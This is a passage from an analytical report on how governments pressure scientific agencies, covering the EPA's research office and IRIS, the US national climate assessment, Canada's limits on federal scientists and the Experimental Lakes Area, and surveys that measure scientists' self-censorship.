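A dismissal also lets a government punish a body that it needs to keep open. The United States uses the bureau's price indexes to adjust tax brackets and Social Security payments, so closing it would cause trouble for the president as well as for economists. Replacing the commissioner causes the president little trouble and leaves those services running.

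The firing may be aimed mainly at the commissioner's successors. A budget cut limits what an agency can study, but even with full funding, a new head who saw a predecessor fired may soften a conclusion, delay a report or avoid a subject without being told to. This caution is hard to detect from outside, so researchers often look for it by surveying government scientists.

Such pressure has limits. Republican senators blocked the candidate for successor who most worried economists, and career staff kept publishing unfavorable data under an acting head. The damage from a dismissal is also easier to repair than the damage from a large budget cut, because the staff and the data remain in place.

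That safeguard depends on the staff having more job security than their chief, and the administration is now weakening that security. A new employment category, Schedule Policy/Career, would remove job protections from an estimated 50,000 federal employees whose work influences policy. Groshen told Mutikani that statisticians do not belong in it because they produce numbers that affect policy but do not make policy. She feared that the administration would include them anyway. If it did, the people who calculate the jobs figures would be nearly as easy to fire as the commissioner.

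## Dissolving research offices: the EPA and the national climate assessment

The labor bureau lost its commissioner but kept many of the people who calculate its figures. An administration that also wants to get rid of an agency's scientists can dissolve their office, merge it into another or move it to a distant city. It can often do this without a new law, because Congress mostly appropriates money to broad accounts and lets agencies arrange their own offices. In 2025 the EPA began closing its research arm this way, and Congress kept funding the agency's science at almost the same level. That year the administration also stopped work on the national climate assessment, a report required by law.

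### A research office that wrote no rules

The EPA's Office of Research and Development had 1,540 positions and 10 facilities around the country, according to *EPA eliminates research and development office as it begins thousands of layoffs* (Daly, 2025). Its scientists developed computer models of how ozone travels and prepared the reviews of ozone and soot that the Clean Air Act requires. The EPA's program offices used this research to write rules on air, water, waste and chemicals.

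In Inside Climate News' *Dismantling of EPA's Scientific Research Arm Fulfills Key Chemical Industry Goal*, Justin Chen, who leads a union council of EPA employees, argued that the EPA deliberately separated assessing a chemical's toxicity from setting limits on it. He argued that scientists in a separate office can judge toxicity without having to defend the limit, whereas the officials who set it know roughly what each possible answer will cost and which companies will object.

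The most contested program was the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), which House appropriators have tried to stop with a rider. A full assessment of a chemical's risk has four steps. Scientists ask whether the chemical can harm people, how the harm changes with the dose, and how much of the chemical people are exposed to. They then combine the answers into an estimate of risk. IRIS carried out the first two steps, and program offices usually did the rest.

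Ethylene oxide, a gas that companies use to sterilize medical equipment, shows how an IRIS assessment can lead to regulation. In 2016 IRIS concluded that the gas was a more potent cause of cancer than scientists had believed. By its estimate, breathing air with one microgram per cubic meter for a lifetime would add about 0.5 percentage points to a person's risk of cancer. Regulators can multiply that figure by the concentration near a plant to estimate the risk there. At 0.02 micrograms per cubic meter, the added risk is 1 in 10,000, which is about the most the EPA normally accepts from a source of toxic air pollution. ProPublica reported that the estimate prompted lawsuits from people living near such plants and that the Biden administration issued stricter rules.

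A technical choice in the second step can therefore be worth a lot of money. The EPA now argues that the statistical model and a cautious upper estimate overstated the danger of ethylene oxide by a factor of up to five. If the true figure is five times lower, the same air carries a risk of 1 in 50,000, and a plant could release five times as much gas before reaching the same limit.

### From rejected cuts to closure

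President Trump's first administration asked Congress to cut the EPA's budget by roughly a quarter to a third in each of its four requests from 2017 to 2020. It requested about $450 million to $485 million a year for Science and Technology, the account that pays for most of the agency's research. Congress provided more than $700 million each time, and the research office survived.

In 2025 the administration moved to close the EPA's research office without waiting for Congress. Staff heard in March that the office might close, and in May the agency said it would move its scientific work into the program offices. Administrator Lee Zeldin announced the closure on July 18, soon after the Supreme Court allowed the administration to proceed with mass layoffs. The EPA began a reduction in force and offered employees a third round of deferred resignations. It said its workforce would fall from 16,155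 in January to 12,448, a drop of 23%.

The research office stood to lose much more than the rest of the agency. Earlier in the year, Democratic staff of the House Science Committee had reviewed documents showing that the EPA could lay off as many as 1,155 of the office's scientists, or 75% of its positions. That was the plan's upper limit, and the EPA reassigned many scientists instead of dismissing them, so the real loss was probably smaller.

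The transfers began on September 22, according to *EPA Eliminated Office of Research and Development* (2026), an entry in the policy tracker of Harvard Law School's EELP. Some of the work went to a new Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions. Unlike the old research office, it is within the administrator's office, where political appointees supervise it.

### Money without an office

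Congress passed the fiscal 2026 spending law in January 2026, again rejecting most of the cuts, as the table shows. The figures come from the House Appropriations Committee, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2026 Appropriations* (2026) and Villafranca (2026), in *FY2027 Appropriations Update*.

| | Fiscal 2025 law | Fiscal 2026 House proposal | Fiscal 2026 law | Fiscal 2027 request | Fiscal 2027 House proposal |
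|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA total | $9.14 billion | $7.01 billion | $8.82 billion | $4.20 billion | $7.04 billion |
| Science and Technology | $756 million | $522 million | $744 million | $508 million | $528 million |

Congress did much less to protect the office itself. In the statement accompanying the law, the appropriations committees acknowledged the reorganization and wrote that they "expect that the Agency's mission and all statutory obligations will continue". That sentence does not require the EPA to keep a research office, a minimum number of scientists or IRIS. The next month the agency notified Congress that it had eliminated the office. Congress was stricter in the same law when it protected the National Science Foundation's directorates.

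Congress has not finished the fiscal 2027 law, which could still change this. The House committee's bill would cut the science account by 29%. The committee proposed a similar cut the year before but accepted a reduction of 1.6%. The Senate committee released its own draft in November 2026, according to the National Association of Counties' *Senate Appropriations Committee releases all twelve appropriations bills* (2026).

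### The official case

Zeldin said the agency's reorganization would save $748.8 million. That is about $202,000 for each of the 3,707 jobs the EPA was cutting, which is plausible for a year's pay, benefits and overhead. The savings could not have come from closing the research office alone, because the whole science account was only slightly larger. Taxpayers also did not see most of the savings in the first year. Congress reduced the EPA's appropriation by $320 million, of which $255 million came from the Superfund program for cleaning up toxic sites. The agency planned to pay for some of that cleanup from a dedicated tax instead.

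The EPA's better argument is that scientists should work closely with the people who use their results. David Fotouhi, the agency's deputy administrator, made it in *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*, the memorandum of April 27, 2026 that ended IRIS's central role. He argued that measuring toxicity involves policy judgments, such as how large a safety margin to apply, and that different laws call for different judgments. The pesticide office already did all four steps itself. Staff in other program offices complained that they had little or no part in IRIS assessments and then lost time adapting them to their own legal requirements, which sometimes delayed protective rules.

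This is a reasonable case for giving program offices a larger role. They wrote the IRIS summaries until the EPA moved the work to the research office in 1996. But during that time, working groups from across the agency had to agree on each result. Fotouhi promises more cooperation in his memo but lets each office make its own judgments. Two offices could therefore publish different estimates for the same chemical, which the EPA created IRIS in 1985 largely to prevent.

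### The dispute over IRIS

On January 27, 2025, a week after Trump returned to office, more than 80 industry groups sent Zeldin a letter asking him to stop regulators from relying on IRIS. The American Chemistry Council, which organized the letter, says that IRIS uses outdated methods, lacks transparency and ignores outside reviewers. Industry groups also point out that Congress never passed a law creating the program.

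Their main scientific complaint, which Fotouhi repeated, is that IRIS makes a cautious assumption at every step and the combined result can be absurd. Fotouhi's example was again ethylene oxide. Critics say the IRIS safe level is at least 10,000 times lower than the amount the human body produces naturally. That is a good reason to check the estimate, but it does not prove the estimate wrong, because IRIS was estimating the cancers that extra exposure would add, and the body's own ethylene oxide might already be causing some.

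Christopher Frey, who ran the research office under President Biden, replied that its work went through intense outside scrutiny and that companies were fighting "a proxy war over the policy by attacking the science". Opponents of IRIS often cite earlier criticism from the National Academies, but the Academies later found that the program had made "significant progress". That finding weakens the case for closing IRIS, since the program was already fixing the faults that reviewers had identified.

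Before making this case, Fotouhi had represented Medline, a company that uses ethylene oxide, as a lawyer in private practice. The EPA told ProPublica that Fotouhi, its deputy administrator, had met all ethics obligations.

### What remained in late 2026

IRIS has essentially stopped working. The EPA reassigned most of IRIS's scientists during 2025 and has not published a report on PFNA, a PFAS chemical, that IRIS completed that April. More than 500 older assessments are still online, with a notice that they are "not necessarily intended for use as regulatory levels". Fotouhi told program offices to review past decisions that relied on them and encouraged outside bodies, which would include state regulators, to do the same. The House's proposed ban on new IRIS assessments, if enacted, may mainly prevent a later administration from restarting the program.

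The new science office is much smaller than the old one. At a House hearing in June 2026, Democrats said it muzzled scientists. The Republican chair, Scott Franklin of Florida, was milder but warned the EPA against "stretching scientific capacity too thin", Bogardus (2026) reported in *Democrats use hearing to slam new EPA science office*.

Some public information has disappeared too. The EPA's 2026 air pollution data lacked the cancer risk estimates that communities had used for decades, according to Mulkey (2026) in *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark*. In September the agency took down its main climate research page, as the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative documented in *EPA's Website on Climate Change Research Goes Dark* (2026).

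### Why the EPA closed them

Industry pressure over particular findings best explains the end of IRIS. The companies whose products it had judged dangerous asked the EPA to stop using it, and the agency adopted their main arguments. In February 2026 the head of the American Chemistry Council called for eliminating the program "once and for all", according to Bloomberg Government's *Industry Group Seeks to End Use of Certain EPA Toxicity Values* (2026). Fotouhi signed the memo two months later, and the National Association of Manufacturers, another large business lobby, said it had supported the move. These groups probably would not have campaigned against IRIS, and the EPA probably would not have closed it, if the program had usually found chemicals safer than companies feared.

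The closure of the whole research office is harder to explain this way. The lobbyists had not asked for mass layoffs, and the office did plenty of work that no industry opposed. The main reason is probably that the administration was shrinking most of the government at the time, but that does not explain why the research office faced much deeper cuts than the rest of the EPA. The administration's dislike of certain subjects may have contributed. SEJ's *An EPA Researcher Details the Agency's Assault on Science* (2026) reports that from January 2025 the administration shut down the office's projects on climate change and environmental justice, and that it fired Thomas Luben, an air quality researcher with 18 years at the agency, for objecting.

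### How moving an office empties it

In 2019 the Agriculture Department lost much of its Economic Research Service, which studies farm incomes, trade and food aid, by relocating it rather than closing it. Agriculture Secretary Sonny Perdue announced in August 2018 that the service would leave Washington, along with an agency that awards research grants. In June 2019 he chose the Kansas City area, about 1,000 miles away, and gave employees roughly a month to decide whether to go.

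The department told 171 employees of the research service to move. Of these, 72 agreed, though some later changed their minds, and 99 refused or did not answer. A relocation order works much like a layoff, except that each employee decides whether to leave, and those who can most easily find another job have the least reason to move. Economists had many other potential employers in Washington. Mick Mulvaney, then Trump's acting chief of staff, told a Republican audience that August that moving offices was "a wonderful way to sort of streamline government", because it was so hard to fire federal workers.

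GAO found that the service published fewer of its main reports after the move. Staff numbers and output had largely recovered by the end of fiscal 2021, but most employees were new and less experienced than the people they had replaced. The department had predicted savings of about $300 million over 15 years, but GAO found that the department's analysis left out important costs, including those of losing staff and disrupting their work.

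Some of the service's research had been unwelcome. In 2018 its economists presented findings that the richest farmers would gain most from Trump's 2017 tax law, and several who left told reporters that they felt punished. But the evidence for retaliation is fairly weak. The grant-making agency also had to move, and it did not publish studies of this kind. The Interior Department was also moving the headquarters of the Bureau of Land Management, which runs public lands, from Washington to the western states. That move covered 328 positions, but only 41 people relocated.

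A general wish to move and shrink federal offices explains all three relocations. But Perdue also wanted to put the research service under the department's chief economist, within the secretary's office. That change would not have reduced rent or brought staff closer to farmers, which suggests a concern with what the economists published. The department dropped the idea after Congress objected. The EPA has since made a similar change with its new science office.

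### The national climate assessment

The EPA could close IRIS easily because no law required it. The Global Change Research Act of 1990 does require the national climate assessment, which the U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP) produces. Under the act, a group of federal agencies must send the president and Congress a scientific assessment at least every four years. It must discuss uncertainties, analyze effects on areas such as farming, energy and health, and project major trends for the next 25 to 100 years. Climate.us' *A response from former USGCRP leaders* (2026) quotes the requirement in full.

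The government has published five assessments since 2000, often late. In 2007 a federal court ordered President George W. Bush's administration to produce an overdue one. The law therefore offers some protection against abandoning the report, but much less against a change of authors, because it does not specify which scientists must write the report.

In 2018 Trump's first administration at most interfered with the timing of the fourth assessment. It released the main volume on November 23, the Friday after Thanksgiving, when few Americans follow the news. The authors had expected to publish in December. The report warned that climate change could eventually cost the United States hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and Trump told reporters, "I don't believe it." The date looks like an attempt to bury the findings, but newspapers covered the report heavily, and federal scientists who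 worked on it said nobody had altered the findings.

The second administration went much further. In April 2025 it halted the sixth assessment, due in 2028, and dismissed the nearly 400 people working on it, telling them it was reevaluating the report's scope. Many of the authors were unpaid volunteers, so dismissing them saved little money. Three months later the program's entire website went offline, including the main public copies of all five assessments, according to Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study*.

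The administration later revived the program under new leadership. In July, Waldman (2026) reported in *The administration has a new climate change office* that the program's new head was Matthew Wielicki, a geochemist and frequent critic of climate science, who had been asking on social media for ideas for the next assessment.

On August 25 the program and the White House science office proposed to amend the fifth assessment, published in 2023, by adding caveats that call its worst-case projections "implausible". UN scientists had said earlier in the year that a worst-case scenario was not plausible, according to SEJ's *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report* (2026), and this would be a good scientific reason to give such a scenario less weight in a new assessment. But an even-handed update would have examined both extremes, and Pacenza and colleagues noted that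 the proposal adds no caveat to the most optimistic projections, which assume very large cuts in emissions and the removal of carbon dioxide from the air.

Hostility to the findings explains the treatment of the climate assessment better than a general policy of saving money or publishing fewer government reports. Such a policy would have given the administration little reason to restart the program and revise an old report. The administration kept the assessment but replaced the people likely to reach conclusions it disliked. This counts as retaliation even though the sixth assessment had not yet produced any findings, because the administration could predict roughly what those people would write. Industry pressure may have played some part, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for IRIS.

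Some of the dismissed scientists are continuing their work outside the government, according to SEJ's *After Trump Scraps Key Climate Report, Scientists Plow Ahead Anyway* (2026). Their report may help cities and companies plan for a warmer climate, but it will not satisfy the 1990 law, which requires an official version by November 2027, four years after the last one. Wielicki is in charge of producing it.

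## Canada's limits on federal scientists and the Experimental Lakes Area

The Trump administration halted the sixth national climate assessment by dismissing its authors. Stephen Harper's Conservative government, which governed Canada from 2006 to 2015, relied more on controlling what federal scientists could tell reporters. In 2012 it also decided to close the Experimental Lakes Area, a research station in northwestern Ontario whose findings had helped bring about limits on detergents and acid rain. The media rules hindered communication of unwelcome findings, but also of many uncontroversial ones. The evidence that the decision to close the station was retaliatory is weaker than the government's critics believed.

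### From a reporter's call to a missed deadline

Until late 2007, staff at Environment Canada, the federal environment department, handled reporters' calls without central control. Quinn (2010), the department's communications chief, complained in a set of slides titled *Media Relations Protocol* that interviews sometimes resulted in "surprises to Minister and Senior Management". The new rules required scientists to tell a supervisor and contact the media relations office when a reporter called. That office could let the scientist reply with "approved lines", reply itself or send the call to the minister's office.

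In 2012 the department explained in writing its process for approving responses to reporters. Except for routine weather questions, the minister's office had to approve every response and decide whether the reporter would get an interview or only written answers. Requests from major news outlets, and policy questions on subjects such as climate change and polar bears, also went to the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister. The explanation appears in a report by Democracy Watch, which campaigns for open government, and the University of Victoria's Environmental Law Centre.

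Officials sometimes scripted scientists' answers. In 2011, when Environment Canada scientists were about to present results confirming a study of pollution in snow near Alberta's oil sands, the communications director sent them 20 likely questions with an answer to each. If asked what a monitoring system would cost, they were to say that they were scientists and could not answer.

That autumn, the Environment Canada researcher David Tarasick and colleagues reported one of the largest ozone losses ever seen above the Arctic. Tarasick told a journalist, "I'm available when Media Relations says I'm available." The department refused another reporter an interview but offered written answers to attribute to Tarasick, even though he had told the media office days earlier that he hadn't provided any answers. Officials began allowing interviews two weeks after the paper came out, when reporters had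 already finished their stories.

Tarasick had a similar experience in 2013, when a campus radio program asked to talk to him about ozone. The Terry Project's *Newly Released Emails Show how the Harper Government Silences Scientists* describes 197 pages of messages sent by at least 17 government employees. A media officer strongly recommended the interview, and another official approved it. The interview was no longer on offer after the producer mentioned an interest in the government's treatment of scientists, apparently because officials were uncomfortable with questions about their own rules.

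Kristi Miller, a salmon geneticist at the fisheries department, published a paper in *Science* in January 2011 on the decline of sockeye salmon in British Columbia's Fraser River. The Privy Council Office refused to let Miller give interviews because a judicial inquiry was examining the same decline. Governments have good reasons to stop officials from commenting on an ongoing inquiry, but this ban mainly kept the paper's leading expert out of the coverage, since the paper was already public and Miller's co-authors could discuss it. Miller finally discussed the work in public that August, as a witness at the inquiry.

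The rules also obstructed harmless stories. In May 2014 The Canadian Press asked to interview Max Bothwell, an Environment Canada scientist who studied an alga known as rock snot. According to Global News' *Trying to get Environment Canada to talk about rock snot*, the request produced 110 pages of emails involving 16 communications staff. One staff member wrote that colleagues were negotiating with the news agency "to buy us more time". The agency published its story without the interview. A background note in the file linked the algae to climate change, which may explain some of the caution.

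The limits on government scientists extended beyond climate change. Scott Dallimore, a government geologist, needed a minister's approval to discuss a flood that happened about 13,000 years ago. In Smithsonian magazine's *Canadian Scientists Explain Exactly How Their Government Silenced Science*, Steven Campana, a shark specialist at the fisheries department, said the rules reduced his interviews from 30 or 40 a year to about three. He received a letter of discipline for an unapproved interview about a great white shark that had followed a kayaker.

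These cases suggest that the government wanted to control its message on nearly everything, rather than punish particular results. But Natural Resources Canada singled out climate change and the oil sands as subjects that needed approval from the minister's office. Officials were therefore ranking research partly by political risk, and a scientist with an unwelcome result on those subjects needed approval from more people.

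### What the rules did to public information

A leaked Environment Canada analysis found that media coverage of climate change science had fallen by more than 80%. It counted newspaper articles featuring four prominent climate scientists who had regularly spoken for the government. There were 99 in the first nine months of 2007, before the new rules, and 12 in the same months of 2008. The United Nations published a major climate assessment in 2007, which probably explains some of the fall. In Global News' *Climate-change scientists feel 'muzzled' by Ottawa*, the department replied that it had responded to 254 climate-related requests in 2008 and 428 in 2009. A response could be an emailed statement, so these totals do not show that reporters could still reach scientists.

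The environment minister told Parliament that the department enabled interviews in "99% of the cases", according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. But in a letter to staff published by The Narwhal, the department's two most senior officials wrote that 246 of 316 interview requests in 2013, or 78%, had led to completed interviews. Even that figure may overstate reporters' access, because it doesn't show how many interviews came too late to use or how many reporters had stopped asking.

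The same letter said that the department's scientists published more than 700 articles in 2012, about as many as in 2006. So the government was not generally keeping results out of journals, though it did in at least one case. Mondaq's *DFO secrecy ran counter to public interest, Information Commissioner says* reports that the fisheries department withheld a 2012 report on a virus in farmed salmon for close to a decade, and that the Information Commissioner later found the withholding unlawful.

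The Information Commissioner, who oversees public access to government records, began investigating the media rules in March 2013 after a complaint from Democracy Watch and the Victoria law center. Suzanne Legault, whom Harper's government had appointed, finished the investigation in February 2018. She found that the written policies were consistent with public access to information but that departments had not applied them that way. The Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada's *2017-2018 Annexes* adds that the government-wide policy had hardly changed between 2002 and 2014. A Liberal government was in power at the start of that period, so the problem was mainly how officials used the policy.

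Legault also saw fear among the public servants who took part, consistent with a union survey of more than 4,000 federal scientists. Six of the seven bodies Legault examined had broken their own policies, according to National Observer's *Harper government broke its own rules by muzzling scientists, investigation finds* (2018). The complaint against the seventh, the defense department, was not well founded.

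None of the published findings dealt with motive, and ministers may not have been responsible for every refusal. A former spokesman for Harper's industry minister said he had to fight civil servants to get a scientist on the phone with a reporter. This is one aide's recollection, but it is plausible, since refusing was usually safer for an official.

### What a whole lake can show

The Experimental Lakes Area consists of 58 small lakes in a remote forest where scientists have worked since 1968. They deliberately pollute or alter a lake, then compare it with its earlier condition and with untouched lakes nearby. They can change one thing and see what happens to the whole ecosystem, whereas a fish population elsewhere might collapse because of farm runoff, fishing, factory waste or all three.

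The first experiments studied the algae that were choking Lake Erie in the 1960s. Soap companies favored the theory that carbon caused the blooms, since phosphorus was a valuable ingredient in their detergents. Lake 227 contained little carbon, so if the companies were right, adding other nutrients would have little effect. David Schindler, who ran the station, added phosphorus and nitrogen, and the lake turned green with algae within weeks.

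That experiment could not separate the effects of the two nutrients, so Schindler's team hung a nylon curtain across the narrow middle of Lake 226. They added carbon and nitrogen to both halves but phosphorus to only one. A thick layer of algae covered the half with phosphorus. Aerial photographs made the result obvious to people with no scientific training, and by 1973 new legislation had forced companies to reformulate their detergents, according to Type Investigations, a nonprofit news organization.

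In 1976 the team began adding sulfuric acid to Lake 223 to imitate acid rain, and continued for eight years. Lake trout wasted away at acid levels too low to kill them directly, because the acid had destroyed their food supply. A laboratory test that kept well-fed trout in acidic water would have missed this. The work helped lead to a 1991 agreement between Canada and the United States to cut the pollution that causes acid rain. Later experiments showed that synthetic estrogen from birth control pills could make a fish population collapse and that newly added mercury quickly reached fish.

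### The closure and the rescue

At 7:55 a.m. on May 17, 2012, a regional director of Fisheries and Oceans Canada, which ran the station, called the half-dozen employees there that day and told them that the station would close within a year and that the department no longer needed them. The government later said that the closure was part of the budget it had announced on March 29, seven weeks before it told the station's staff.

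The department spent about $2 million a year on the station, which had 17 employees. Outside grants of $300,000 to $1 million a year paid for the experiments but rarely for long-term monitoring. Ending federal funding therefore threatened records that went back more than 40 years.

The Ecological Society of America (2012) and other scientific associations wrote to the fisheries minister in June to oppose the closure. In July more than a thousand protesters, many in lab coats, marched to Parliament with a coffin to mourn "the death of evidence". Petitions had nearly 20,000 signatures by September, according to the opposition New Democrats' *Experimental Lakes Area* (2012). A poll released by the Council of Canadians, a campaign group that opposed the closure, found that 73% of Canadians and 60% of Conservatives were against the cut.

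When federal funding ran out on March 31, 2013, the department barred scientists from working at or visiting the station. Chris Metcalfe of Trent University had an $800,000 federal grant to study nanosilver, tiny antibacterial particles used in consumer products, and planned to add them to a lake that summer. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Canada Shutters Research Lakes Facilities* reported that Metcalfe might have to abandon the study.

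The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a think tank based in Winnipeg, emerged as a possible operator in October 2012. In April 2013 Ontario offered to help keep the station open. The province later committed up to $2 million a year, according to IISD's *Experimental Lakes Area to Remain Open*. This roughly replaced the lost federal budget. Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2013) announced an agreement with the institute that May and promised to sample the lakes over the summer to avoid a gap in the long-term records.

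The institute took over in April 2014. Schindler, by then at the University of Alberta, wrote that Manitoba was also contributing and that it was unclear how many of the department's scientists would move to the new operator.

### Testing the claim of retaliation

The government's main explanation was the need to reduce the deficit. The fisheries department said it had reviewed all its activities and would concentrate on conservation and managing fish stocks. It said universities were better suited to whole-lake experiments. A minister wrote in a November 2012 answer on openparliament.ca that the department's other laboratories would "more than adequately" meet its needs.

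This claim was true only of the research the department still wanted. Its laboratories in Winnipeg, Burlington and Sault Ste. Marie studied fish habitat, invasive carp and lampreys, but none could replace the lakes. A spokesperson acknowledged that the department would stop doing research that required whole lakes, according to The Narwhal's *Future of Experimental Lakes Area Still Uncertain* (2013). Universities would have struggled to take over because the government had just frozen a grant program that helped pay the running costs of large research facilities.

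Gary Goodyear, the junior minister for science, argued in March 2013 that smaller experiments would save money and protect the lakes. Schindler (2014), in *Canadian Science Goes Down the Drain*, replied that the station had repeatedly shown how small experiments could lead to bad policy, and that an independent audit had found no lasting damage. Goodyear's argument was poor, but it doesn't show that he wanted to punish the research program, since he may have misunderstood it.

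Critics stressed how little money the closure would save, but small savings are weak evidence of retaliation because departments often meet savings targets by adding up small cuts. Locking out Metcalfe's team is harder to explain as a way to save money, since Metcalfe already had a grant and letting the team in for one summer would probably have cost the department little. Officials may have worried about liability at an unstaffed site, but they may also have been indifferent to the research.

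The station's history supports a more ordinary explanation for the closure. Schindler wrote that the station had been a poor fit for the fisheries department for at least 20 years, because the department's managers wanted research on fish and did not see why they should study whole ecosystems. Scientists said in 2012 that the department had tried to get rid of the station before, under both Liberal and Conservative governments. A budget review would have given managers a chance to drop a program they did not want.

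No publicly available internal document shows that anyone chose to close the station because of its findings. Emails do show that the department hired Gerry Protti, an oil lobbyist, for $21,000 to advise on the transfer, according to *Top oil lobbyist was hired to help* (2014), a news report reposted on the blog Democracy Astray. But Protti's contract began in December 2012, seven months after the staff call, so it is not evidence that the oil industry asked for the closure.

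The department had also just awarded the station's scientists new internal grants. The blog post *Minister Shea tries, unsuccessfully, to defend cancellation of Experimental Lakes Area* (2012) reported that these totaled close to $200,000, including money for work on adapting to climate change. The government answered that the grants came from its normal planning process, which had continued while it wrote the budget. A department trying to punish these scientists would have been unlikely to give them more money, although the decision to close the station may have come from above the department.

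The same budget bill contained a much clearer case of retaliation. It abolished the National Round Table on the Environment and the Economy, a federal advisory body that had recommended putting a price on carbon emissions. According to Maclean's' *The carbon tax*, Foreign Minister John Baird asked in the House of Commons why taxpayers should "pay for more than 10 reports promoting a carbon tax". The environment minister later seemed to distance himself from that explanation. Still, Baird had named the unwelcome advice as a reason for closing the Round Table, and no minister is known to have done the same for the Experimental Lakes Area.

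Baird's remark makes it more believable that the government would close a research station over its results, but retaliation remains unproven. The station's best-known findings were decades old, and the cut came in an ordinary budget round. The government was weakening environmental laws at the time and may have welcomed having less research that could support new ones. But the department probably would have cut the station anyway, because it had little interest in this kind of science.

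### Why Parliament did not stop the closure

The closure was part of Bill C-38, a budget bill of more than 400 pages that also changed environmental laws. The Conservatives had won a majority in 2011, so they could pass the bill without opposition votes. A Conservative member who wanted to keep the station open would realistically have had to oppose the whole bill, and with it the government. One Conservative, Harold Albrecht, presented petitions asking the government to keep funding the station, according to openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #180 of the 41st Parliament, 1st session* (2012).

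Bill C-38 became law on June 29, 2012, six weeks after the call to staff. Canadian officials could be almost certain that Parliament would pass it, whereas NASA was guessing what Congress would do when it began shutting down its electric aircraft project in 2025. Opposition members could demand explanations, and in March 2013 they forced a debate on the government's treatment of science, but they could not restore the funding.

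Ontario used its own budget to help keep the Experimental Lakes Area open when Parliament could not. The province also owned the land, and an earlier agreement between the two governments made the federal government responsible for cleaning up the site. This gave federal officials a practical reason to negotiate, since abandoning the station would have saved money but left them with the cleanup.

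The protests did not persuade the federal government to keep running the station, and it is harder to say what else they achieved. Schindler believed that public outrage had made the government look for a new operator instead of closing the station. But Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Statement from the Office of the Minister of Fisheries and Oceans* (2013) dates the first talks with possible operators to May 2012, the month of the staff call. The campaign more likely made the search succeed, by giving Ontario a popular cause to support and making it embarrassing for federal officials to let the talks fail.

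## How fear changes what scientists study and say, and how it is measured

Self-censorship is a scientist's own decision to drop, reword or withhold work to avoid political trouble. It usually leaves no record, unlike Canada's media rules, which left emails and refused interviews. Researchers have tried to measure self-censorship by asking scientists what they changed, tracking the wording of grants, and comparing what scientists publish before and after a threat. There is good evidence that political attacks change how scientists describe their work, but much less about how much research the attacks prevent.

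### A vote that failed and a list that spread

In July 2003 Representative Patrick Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, proposed an amendment to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behavior. He called the studies "much less worthy of taxpayer funding" than research on devastating diseases. The amendment failed by two votes.

At a hearing that October, Republicans asked NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, to justify ten grants. A committee staffer then sent NIH the wrong document, which listed more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. Most of the grants concerned sexual behavior, drug use and other subjects related to HIV. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had compiled the list. Republicans apologized and asked NIH to ignore the list, but Zerhouni ordered a review of every grant on it. The review found all the grants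 scientifically sound, and none lost funding.

This makes the episode unusually useful, because lost funding cannot explain what the researchers did next. In *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 of them and then surveyed all 162 people whose grants the critics had named, of whom 82 responded.

About half (51%) said they now removed sensitive words from the titles and summaries of their NIH applications. The words included "gay", "AIDS", "needle-exchange" and "sex workers". One researcher now called sex workers "women at risk". Researchers said NIH project officers often recommended such edits.

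Another 24% described changing more than their wording, though some of them had probably edited words too. Of these, 7% reframed their studies, for example by studying married heterosexual couples instead of single people with minority sexual preferences. The other 17% dropped studies or chose not to renew them. Four researchers changed careers. Two took jobs with guaranteed salaries, one left the country, and one gave up academic research.

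Most of the researchers kept seeking NIH money, and all but eight had already applied again. Over half thought NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behavior, but only about a third thought their own chances had fallen, apparently because they expected the editing to work.

The study's main weakness is its reliance on people's explanations of their own behavior two or three years later. Scientists routinely adapt proposals to suit funders, and Kempner counted only the changes that researchers blamed on the controversy. The researchers may have misremembered their reasons, and the study had no comparison group of similar researchers who had not been attacked.

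### What non-response allows

Of the 162 people sent Kempner's survey, 82 answered, and 42 of them had removed sensitive words. The share among all 162 could be anywhere from 26%, if none of the other 80 had done so, to 75%, if all of them had. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about the people who did not answer. The same calculation puts the share who dropped studies between 9% and 58%.

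The truth probably lies between the two extremes. Three people told Kempner they would not take part because they feared a subpoena for the data, while eight were enthusiastic about the study, so fear and anger probably distorted the sample in opposite directions. Even using the lower limits, at least a quarter of these researchers said they had changed their wording, and about 14 had dropped a study, because of the threat, although no one lost a grant over it.

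### Surveys of government scientists

The best-known survey of government scientists is PIPSC's *The Big Chill* (2013). PIPSC, the largest union of Canadian federal scientists, invited 15,398 members to take part, and 4,069 (26%) did.

The headline result was that 90% did not feel they could speak freely to the media about their work. This mostly reflects the government's communications rules, which required approval for interviews, so an unafraid scientist could have given the same answer. A better measure of fear is the question about a departmental decision that could harm the public. In response, 86% said they could not share their concerns publicly without fear of censure or retaliation.

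Respondents also reported direct interference. In the survey, 37% said that managers or public relations staff had prevented them from answering a question from the public or media in the previous five years. 24% said that someone had often or sometimes asked them to exclude or alter information in a government document for non-scientific reasons. Half knew of cases in which political interference had compromised health, safety or the environment, but this does not show how common such cases were, because hundreds of respondents may have had the same one in mind.

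PIPSC gave a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, which accounts for chance variation in a random sample but not for the possibility that the three-quarters who did not respond had different experiences.

The union PIPSC surveyed its members again in 2017 for *Defrosting Public Science*, after Justin Trudeau's government had relaxed the media rules. Just over half still said they could not speak freely. The large drop from the earlier survey suggests that many of the earlier answers were about the rules. The remaining answers could reflect lasting caution or managers who had not changed their habits.

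In the United States, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has surveyed federal scientists since 2005. *Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration* (Goldman, Carter and colleagues, 2020) analyzed the group's 2018 survey. To measure self-censorship, the survey asked whether scientists had avoided working on climate change, or using the phrase, without an explicit instruction to do so. At the EPA 31% agreed, compared with 26% at the Interior Department, 16% at NOAA and 5% at the CDC. Because the question combined avoiding the work with avoiding the phrase, a scientist who wrote "extreme weather" instead would give the same answer as one who abandoned a climate study.

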